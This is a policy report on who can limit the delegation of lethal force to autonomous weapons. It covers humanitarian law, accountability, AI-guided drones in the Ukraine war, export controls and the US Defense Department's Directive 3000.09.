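# Who Can Limit the Delegation of Lethal Force to AI, and How Politically Feasible It Is

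## What delegating lethal force means and who can limit it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, including ship-mounted guns that automatically fire on incoming missiles and, at the crudest, landmines. Many newer ones fly over an area searching for a radar or a vehicle and strike whatever matches a stored description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armies are loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and what they target.

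No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. States have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that in November 2026 they gave their experts two more years and left open whether the result will be legally binding. Engineers, parts suppliers, investors, ministry buyers, lawyers and officers are all involved with such a weapon before it kills. Any of them could refuse to take part or agree on a condition, but whether that changes anything depends on who does it and when.

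### Where the definition draws the line

A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does after activation. In the ICRC's account, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of tank. If the two match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. None of this requires AI, though machine learning can make the matching harder to predict.

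Several related technologies do not count as delegating lethal force. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video and decides to fire. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, sometimes with very capable AI, but a person decides whether to attack. A missile that steers itself towards a target its crew has already chosen is also excluded, however advanced its steering.

The border cases are harder, and the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts argued over them until the last night of its 2026 session. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave his reading of the agreed wording in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. He said the test is what a weapon can do, not what its designers intended. A weapon falls outside the definition if the attackers have picked out a particular enemy formation for it to work through, but inside if they have named only a category of target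 and the machine finds the members. On his reading, a drone with an approval button would still count as autonomous if its software can also run without the button.

### Approval, supervision and neither

Under the strictest arrangement, known as having a human "in the loop", the system finds a target and waits for a person to approve the strike. Under supervision, with a human "on the loop", the system strikes unless a person stops it. With some weapons the human is "out of the loop", meaning nobody can intervene after launch, because the designers provided no communication link or the enemy has jammed it.

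If the operator is distracted or the radio fails, a weapon that needs the operator's approval does not fire, but one that the operator only supervises attacks unless its designers made it break off when the link drops. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that armies use most of these weapons where there are no civilians.

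A human can also approve a strike without being able to verify the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gather information about the object, judge how reliable that information is, decide the object's legal status, and confirm that it is the object about to be hit. Suppose an operator has ten seconds, one video image and a box that the software has drawn around a truck. She can look at the image, but she has no second source to compare it with and no time to find out who was driving the truck that morning. If the software was right the last fifty times, she will probably press the button, a habit known as automation bias. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, asked states to prevent and mitigate this bias.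 Her click will be logged as human approval and may also take the weapon out of the legal category of autonomous weapons, so a buyer who wants to avoid the rules for that category has a reason to keep the approval step even if no operator can use it well.

A commander who launches a weapon with no approval step may still foresee its effects better than the operator with the truck, if the weapon operates for only twenty minutes over a patch of sea that holds only warships. Human control, meaning a person's ability to understand, limit and stop the use of force, thus depends more on information, time and a working means of intervention than on whether the weapon has an approval step.

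There is disagreement over how much human control can come before launch. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input cannot replace control during use, and that armies may have to run these systems at human speed. Turkey told the expert group on 4 September that control does not mean constant direct control at every phase. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to approve each strike.

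### What the law already demands

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers autonomous weapons like any others, as the UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

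These rules are easy for a machine to apply in some settings and close to unworkable in others. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in an hour, but a bus carrying troops is an objective only while it carries them. People are even harder to classify. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor.

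Lawyers disagree about when a human must make these judgements. The ICRC holds that only people may make them, and that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. On this view, the commander must be sure before launch that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it operates. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target before it has been found. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles in search of a target. People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then finds a match and dives on the radar, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari argues that either the machine may lawfully carry out part of the verification or no autonomous weapon could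 ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw.

Sari's argument seems logically stronger, but in practice his position and the ICRC's are close, at least with present technology. Sari accepts that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems. He also regards handing the decision back to an operator as operationally self-defeating. His account therefore leaves a weapon that breaks off its attack whenever civilians or their property are at risk, while the ICRC wants armies to use autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent.

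Governments disagree about whether the existing rules are enough. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a September 2026 meeting that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, that these weapons have big advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of control. The US delegate wanted more work on how the existing rules apply. Austria answered that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Words such as "feasible" and "excessive" leave a lot of room for interpretation, and a government that trusts its own lawyers loses nothing by leaving them vague.

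The other complaint is that existing law lacks certain rules, which better compliance would not supply. It has no specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and no rule limiting autonomous weapons to objectives such as tanks and radars. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding both to the experts' text.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to review new weapons before using them. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapons review can stop a weapon outright, but each state reviews its own weapons and no outside body checks the result. Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, reminded the expert group that it reviews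 weapons only according to its own obligations. The United States never ratified the protocol either and reviews weapons under Pentagon policy.

Software makes the review harder. The ICRC says a state must repeat the review when machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. How large the change must be is unsettled, and the US delegate listed the review of modified systems among the questions the experts ran out of time for.

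### Who answers for an unlawful strike

A commander whose autonomous weapon hits the wrong target is the most obvious person to hold responsible, but would be hard to convict of a war crime because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who launches a weapon in good faith has usually committed no crime if it hits a school bus by mistake. Command responsibility does not apply either, because a munition is not a subordinate, and the doctrine covers only superiors who knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes.

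A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for their violations, whether or not any individual can be convicted. But victims have difficulty finding a court to hear their claims, because foreign states are generally immune before national courts for acts of war, and international courts need a state's consent. The manufacturer may be even harder to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of the dangers it knew about.

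The GGE on LAWS draft stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and no government seriously argues otherwise. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, went further in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), saying that accountability is possible only where a person had meaningful control. To blame the operator who had ten seconds, a court has to show what she could have done differently.

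Even perfect prosecution would be a weak limit beforehand, because it starts after people have died. The force under suspicion holds the sensor logs and software versions that would serve as evidence, and the prosecutor often works for the same state. Prosecution also deters only people who expect to be charged, and the ministry official who bought the weapon years earlier does not. It does help at the moment of launch, since an officer who believes she will answer for every strike has good reason to refuse a weapon whose behavior she cannot predict. That belief depends on records, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the experts' final text lost its references to predictability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

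### One munition from design to investigation

A loitering munition might fly for two hours, using a camera to find truck-mounted rocket launchers. At the design stage, engineers decide whether it needs human approval before it attacks, what it does if it loses its communications link, and how certain a target identification must be. They or their employer can decline the job. They can also build the approval step into the hardware so that a later software update can't remove it.

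The munition needs a camera, a processor and an engine. The makers of these parts can refuse to sell them, and the governments of exporting countries can deny a licence or require a promise about end use. A buyer who is refused can often turn to another supplier, because many such parts are ordinary commercial goods. International rules on this stage are still limited. The Arms Trade Treaty covers trade in autonomous weapons, but on 3 September 2026 the chair of the expert group dropped a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful ones, because some delegations rejected its treaty-like "shall". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript records that Austria and Brazil regretted the loss and that Armenia asked for some text on transfers.

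The next stage is funding. A legislature can withhold money or attach conditions to it, a public research fund can make human control a condition of eligibility, and a bank or pension fund can exclude the company from its portfolio. The defence ministry then buys the weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes procurement as the phase when buyers specify the requirements for human-machine interaction and carry out legal reviews and assurance, in an event note published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). A ministry that writes "the munition shall not strike without operator approval" into the contract sets a limit for every unit it receives. A supplier of the AI can try to put the same limit into its terms of sale.

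The reviewing lawyer can find the munition unlawful, or lawful only against certain targets in certain places. The test authority can refuse to certify it. A hypothetical example shows why each depends on the other. Suppose the software recognises 95 of every 100 launchers and mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a launcher. In a district with 10 launchers and 1,000 civilian trucks, it will match, on average, 9.5 launchers and 10 civilian trucks, so more than half of its matches will be wrong. On a stretch of front with 10 launchers and only 20 civilian trucks, the same software will average 0.2 false matches, and about 98 in 100 matches will be launchers. To get that result in the district, the engineers would have to cut the rate at which it mistakes trucks for launchers fiftyfold. A test on a range with no civilian trucks would not reveal this problem.

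This gives real power to whoever authorises the mission. A senior commander can limit the munition to the front, thirty minutes and a single strike. The GGE on LAWS draft listed target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements as the things to restrict. The operator can decline to launch or, if the communications link holds, abort the dive. After a bad strike, investigators, a court or a parliamentary committee can demand the logs, and the ministry can ground the fleet or order a software change.

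If a firm or investor refuses to take part early on, the refusal affects every unit, but another firm or investor can step in. Someone who refuses at the point of a strike is hard to replace in the moment, but that refusal affects only one strike, and the person is under orders and perhaps under fire. Limits set early can also be removed later. If the approval step exists only in software, a wartime update can delete it from every unit overnight, and whether anyone repeats the legal review depends on the state that sent the update.

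### Authority, interest and the means to make a limit hold

Whether a limit is politically feasible depends on the authority, interest and means of the actor that would impose it. An actor has authority if it is entitled to impose the limit, whether on one sale, one army or every party to a treaty. It has an interest if it believes the limit would serve it, considering money, reputation, votes and security as well as conscience. It has the means if it can make the limit hold against those who want it gone, through inspection, control of money, military discipline, a court order or a lack of alternative suppliers. The camera maker in the example has authority over its own sales and perhaps a reputation to protect, but it cannot stop a competitor from filling the order. The defence minister has authority over the whole programme and ample means, but she may have no interest in imposing a limit.

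That pattern is common. The offices that could forbid a weapon are mostly the ones that have to win the war, and they gain speed and keep their soldiers out of danger by using it. Much of the harm from errors falls on foreign civilians, who have no say in the decision. Rivalry adds to this, since two hostile states might both prefer that neither had the weapon, and each would still build it for fear of being the only one without it. The ICRC says anti-personnel mines have never quite disappeared because states are reluctant to renounce a weapon before potential adversaries do. Checking a rival's promise is unusually difficult with autonomous weapons, because a munition that waits for approval can look identical from the outside to one that doesn't.

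Campaign groups and states without such arsenals want limits but cannot impose them. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states backed negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of those states are parties to the CCW and make up a majority of its members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so they cannot start the talks on their own.

Interests can shift, though. Commanders do not want weapons that hit their own troops, and armies already restrict most autonomous weapons without a treaty requiring it. States have also given up weapons before fielding them, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. The ICRC attributes the full compliance that followed to this timing, since no army had to give up a laser it already had. Armies fielded autonomous weapons that attack missiles and radars long ago, but the ICRC believes states can still give up those that attack people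 before fielding them.

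## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and the people who build and field them

Ukraine and Russia launch thousands of drones at each other every day, and people still fly most of them, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026). Both armies are adding software that can finish an attack without a pilot, and some of it may also choose the target. Engineers, commanders and the ministries that buy the drones can directly limit how this software is used, while chip makers and the governments that license exports can try to limit it indirectly.

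### Why the armies want autonomy

The standard attack drone in this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the video and steers it into the target. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so each side jams the other's frequencies, and a drone that loses its signal just short of the target usually misses. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that pilots also miss because they are tired, frightened or badly trained.

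Pilots are scarce too. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts Russia's manpower advantage at about three to one, and Ukrainian developers hope software will let each pilot do more. An executive at the Kyiv firm Kvertus said in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* that Ukraine originally relied on drones because it had much less artillery than Russia. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukrainian companies went from making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov credits drones with over 95% of strikes, though that figure includes drones without AI.

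Software that takes over from the pilot for the last stretch of the flight prevents many of the misses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and concluded that the software raises an FPV drone's hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, as The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports. One or two drones can then achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells a module with this software for roughly $70, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. Both sets of figures rely on accounts from people who make or use the software. But even if the true hit rate with software were only 45%, a unit that switched it off would need about three times as many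 drones for the same number of hits.

### Who picks the target

With terminal guidance, the pilot picks an object on the screen while the video still works, and the software keeps the drone heading for it if the signal is lost. Forces News describes this phase as the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds, so a person has seen the target very recently. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, but the software may lock onto something else, or a civilian may walk into view, and nobody can call the drone off once the signal is lost.

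With machine selection, a person sends the drone to an area and the software looks for anything that matches its stored examples. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding the drone to the target's area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own, even without contact with the operator.

Terminal guidance and machine target selection share much of their software. Simple terminal guidance follows a patch of pixels, which a shadow or a line of trees can disguise. Azhnyuk's version recognises the target as an object, so it can keep tracking a vehicle that drives through shade. A drone that can recognise a truck it is following has part of what it needs to recognise a truck nobody has pointed out. Engineers who improve terminal guidance therefore bring machine selection closer, whether or not they want it.

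Target recognition is still crude. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian footage comes from cheap analog cameras. Software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, she said, but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

### What each side has fielded

Breaking Defense reported that Bondar could confirm AI guidance on only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv put on contract in 2024. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on mid-range fixed-wing drones to 2026, without giving numbers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in use against enemy targets and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every front-line drone to have these functions,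 but its counts of products and companies don't show what share of drones has them today.

Drone manufacturers have a commercial incentive to exaggerate their use of AI. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI, since a manufacturer needs to set its drone apart. Mamediieva (2025), in *Military AI*, complains that people often call a drone "autonomous" when it only follows a pre-programmed routine.

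Russia has terminal guidance as well. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes on targets its operators have chosen, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Citing an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the research firm Molfar, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but her account does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. They may instead have been navigating to fixed points without satellites.

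The evidence that machines have selected their own targets in combat is thin and conflicting. CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. But a drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to any operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later sent other drones to check and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls his statements the only evidence of such deaths so far.

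The Hornet, a Ukrainian drone that attacks supply vehicles far behind the front, may be a more important case. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). It is unclear from his description whether an operator confirms each strike. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon, and its use contradicts the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's claim that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging targets. Supply roads also carry civilian trucks, which the software may mistake for military ones.

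Public information often does not show how far a human was involved in a particular attack, as Anews notes, so outsiders can seldom settle such questions. The evidence suggests that terminal guidance is now common and that machine selection of targets is somewhere between experiment and early use. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard similarly said that both sides have the capability but neither uses it widely. He expected that to change within 18 months.

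### Limits by design and by order

UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, but that the country has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The UN experts' final text of September 2026 does not fill this gap for engineers, since, according to Human Rights Watch, it dropped its references to design and development. Much therefore depends on what developers build into the weapons and what commanders order.

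A developer can restrict the **target class** by training the software to attack only certain objects on its own, such as tanks and air-defence vehicles. This keeps it from attacking people, whom it cannot sort into soldiers and civilians. The restriction sacrifices much of the drones' military use, because drones in this war also hunt infantry and supply trucks. A developer can also easily undo it with an update that adds people, since the ministry's training data already include infantry. Interceptors, the drones that bring down other drones, lose almost nothing under the restriction, and the argument for letting software act alone is strongest for them.

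A limit on **area** keeps a drone from attacking in a town or near its own side's trenches. It only works if the drone can determine its position, and jamming disrupts satellite navigation too. The expert in UNN worries that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could lead a drone to threaten friendly forces or civilians. The tactical drawback is that an enemy vehicle can escape by leaving the permitted area. Commanders have to set the area for each mission, so any of them can make it too large.

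**Duration** matters because the area a drone can reach grows with the square of its search time. A drone that may search for two minutes at 100 kilometres an hour can reach anything within 3.3 kilometres, an area of about 35 square kilometres. With twenty minutes it can reach about 3,500 square kilometres, and its commander's information about civilians there is older by the time it strikes. The drawback of a short limit is that the drone can't wait for a target. The time limit is another mission setting, though no software update can extend it beyond what the battery or fuel allows.

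The power to **abort** lets an operator spare a surrendering soldier or a passing car. It usually requires a radio link, which jamming cuts. It also requires the operator to be watching, so one person cannot supervise fifty drones. An overstretched unit can remove this safeguard without changing the software, by giving each operator more drones than he can watch. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre that carries the video and commands. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the fibre adds weight and its length limits the drone's range.

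**Loss-of-link behaviour** is the setting that most affects delegation. When a drone loses its signal, it can crash, turn back, fly on until it regains contact, or continue the attack. A designer could let it continue the attack only if a person has already locked a target, which would permit terminal guidance but not an unsupervised search. That rule would also waste every drone that the enemy jams before the pilot has found a target, and units losing drones this way have the strongest reason to ask for its removal. They can turn the search function on themselves if it is only switched off in the menu, but they need another developer if the original one never included it.

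**Records** let investigators find out what the pilot saw and locked, and they help engineers correct errors, but they don't stop a strike. Keeping them hinders combat little. However, the explosion destroys anything stored on the drone, so only data sent back before the link failed will survive. Users can also delete logs or never switch them on. The Delegation of Ukraine (2025) told the UN that the country had created transparent mechanisms to monitor the receipt and use of weapons from its partners, so wartime record-keeping is possible when donors ask for it. But Ukrainian factories built 96% of the drones Kyiv contracted in 2024, so most of those drones fall outside any donor's monitoring.

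Nearly all of these limits share a weakness, which is that a unit that dislikes one guidance module can fit another. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian forces favour FPV drones partly because they can quickly adapt them with interchangeable parts. Engineers also disagree about full autonomy. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm is not pursuing it, and pointed out that Tesla has spent ten years on self-driving without making a product people can be sure of. Azhnyuk still hopes full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". More than 200 companies are in the market, so Chulyk's decision limits little beyond his own products. Commanders have a more durable reason for restraint because they have their own troops to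 protect.

### Chips, export controls and training data

Since 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have restricted exports to Russia of electronics that its weapons need, using a common list with processors and memory chips at the top. The restrictions have not kept suitable computers out of Russian drones. According to Kryzhanivska, Russia's autonomous systems use cheap, widely available components, including the Raspberry Pi 4, a British-designed computer popular with hobbyists, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

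It is harder to say what sanctions have kept out. Russia may use the cheap board because it cannot get better processors. But Ukrainian firms, which can buy from the West, also use inexpensive cameras and $50 to $100 modules, because few armies want to put costly electronics in a single-use drone. Sanctions probably raise the prices Russia pays and slow deliveries. If middlemen tripled the price of a $100 board, equipping 100,000 drones would cost $30 million instead of $10 million, which a state at war can afford.

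A maker of such boards has little power to stop this, even if it wants to. It sells through distributors to schools, factories and hobbyists, and rarely learns where a board ends up. A buyer it cut off could switch to a Chinese substitute. Much of the software is open source, so anyone can download it, and customs checks can't prevent that. At the UN in October 2025, Ukraine asked all countries to stop supplying Russia with dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), but the December strike suggests that the appeal achieved little.

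Chip controls also cannot limit delegation specifically, because the same board can run terminal guidance on a target a pilot chose or select a target nobody has seen. An effective export ban would reduce the number of AI-guided drones of both kinds, but Russia would still decide how much to delegate to the ones it had. Controls are more likely to work on parts that few firms make, such as small jet engines or high-grade thermal cameras, but they would still need China's cooperation.

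Training data may offer more control than hardware. Russian tanks and trucks under trees, in snow or at dusk look different from stock photographs, so developers benefit from battlefield footage, and Ukraine's defence ministry owns 5 million labelled frames of it. The ministry has given more than 100 companies access to Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform for training military AI that focuses on aerial targets. It also runs the marketplace where units choose their drone software. It could make access to the data and the marketplace conditional on, for example, excluding people from the targets that software may select by itself. Developers could avoid the condition by training on public data, as the makers of ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition system, did. But they would lose the best footage and their main customer, which is a bigger loss than any chip maker can threaten.

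### Ukraine's interests and restraint in wartime

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, said AI is "about our survival" but denied that the aim is full autonomy (Associated Press, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, 2026). Ukraine has a military reason to move fast, but it also has a diplomatic reason to keep a person involved in decisions to use lethal force, because Britain's defence ministry helps fund the centre and Ukraine wants closer integration with Western armies.

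That may explain Ukraine's reported position on a treaty. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol, or were ready to, at the UN conference of November 2026. The news site LB.ua lists it among those that supported or could accept one. Both outlets rely on the same article in *The Guardian*, so neither independently confirms the other, and "could accept" may mean only that Ukraine would not have objected. Ukraine's statement to the UN a year earlier backed the CCW in general terms without mentioning autonomous weapons.

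Still, the position would make sense. A protocol that restricted machine selection of targets would still allow terminal guidance, which accounts for most of what Ukraine is known to use. The Hornet might need an operator's confirmation or tighter limits on area and time. In return, Ukraine would gain a rule, at least on paper, against Russian drones that choose targets over its cities. A less flattering explanation is that Ukraine could endorse a binding mandate without giving anything up, because Russia was sure to block it.

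Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state under existential threat will use whatever means it can, a view other sceptics share. He also thinks the human in the loop is largely an illusion, because an operator who overrules the software gains nothing by being right. Recent events partly support his first claim. European states that were not at war have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines over Russian threats, as ThePrint noted.

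Ukraine's conduct doesn't fit the strong form of the claim. In the fifth year of a full-scale invasion, its ministry still forbids fully autonomous operation. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities and civilians. So restraint is possible during a war, but the known examples sacrifice little military advantage. With terminal guidance, a pilot can choose the target and the drone can still overcome most jamming, so the army loses few hits by keeping the pilot. Software that can't recognise civilians would make a poor weapon over a city anyway. Human choice starts to be a military disadvantage with the Hornet, which flies beyond the range of an ordinary pilot's radio, and the evidence of restraint is weakest for that drone.

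If cost decides whether people choose the targets, engineers can protect human choice by making it cheaper. One system in testing lets a person choose a target from a hundred kilometres away. A reconnaissance drone photographs a particular vehicle from several angles, and a cheap attack drone uses the pictures to find only that vehicle. In a demonstration, rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. In that time, a target could drive away or pick up passengers.

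However, better links and pictures do not help with speed. Tsvok told Reuters, in the interview that Military Times carried, that Ukraine works on the principle of a human in the loop, but that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. If Russia removes its operators from the loop first and wins engagements because of it, Ukrainian commanders who keep theirs will lose soldiers as well as drones as a result.

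## Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon offices that apply it

The United States has had an official policy on deploying autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires a few senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed services develop or field them, but it does not ban any weapons. It also assigns duties to lawyers, testers and commanders. All of these people work for the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), which can rewrite the directive when it chooses.

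### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, classifies a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For both the directive and the chair of the UN expert group, a particular enemy formation counts as a specific group, but a whole category of target does not. By the directive's definition, the terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval.

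Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior approval. A weapon supervised by an operator is exempt when it defends an occupied base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as it fires at objects and not at people. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels are exempt too, as are weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as a microwave beam that stalls an engine. Every other autonomous weapon needs senior approval, including any that would attack people or hunt for trucks behind enemy lines.

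The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. Suppose a loitering munition's software could search for rocket launchers by itself, but the Army declares that it will only send the munition against launchers an operator has chosen. The Army could then field it without senior approval, even though it would be autonomous under the UN chair's reading, which is based on what a weapon can do. Two rules make the exemption harder to abuse. Officials should document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, may not use or modify a weapon beyond its exempt purpose without specific approval.

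The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern cyber systems.

### Two approvals and a waiver

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development, so any one of them can stop it. For most programmes, formal development starts once engineers have finished a preliminary design. Anyone in the department can research, prototype and experiment before then without their approval. A second review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. "Fielding" means any operational use, so a prototype that a unit takes into combat needs this approval too.

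The first review mostly covers design and plans. The officials must verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intend, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its designers must have accounted for the risk to anything that is not a target and made failures unlikely. The officials also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

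At the second review, they need evidence from tests that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including the ways an enemy might try to confuse it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon and switch its functions on and off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures, and lawyers must have completed their full review. For the munition that hunts rocket launchers, the officials would ask at the first review how the designers plan to prevent it from attacking civilian trucks, and at the second whether tests showed that it avoids them.

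A weapon that has passed both reviews must repeat them if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from what officials approved, but the directive does not define "substantially".

Any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Pentagon to publish it. But a waiver removes only the senior review. The directive's rules on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply, so even in an emergency the Army's own lawyers would have to do their review.

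### Why the standard is not a ban

The directive requires the department to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgment by approving each strike, or by choosing the area, time and type of target and then launching a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose office rewrote the directive complains that people inside and outside the Pentagon misread it. He writes that it does not prohibit any autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

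Pentagon statements have added to the confusion. In April 2026 the department revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish the new version. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require the department to keep to it.

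Breaking Defense noted that the 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limit on developing autonomous weapons. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved that version. A successor could replace it, or take limits out, without a vote in Congress, which is why some members want to put the directive into law.

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to revise it and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Trump wanted the new text to fit his wider policy of removing barriers to military AI. That policy also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines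 as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition is compatible with supervision after launch and does not require anyone to approve a strike.

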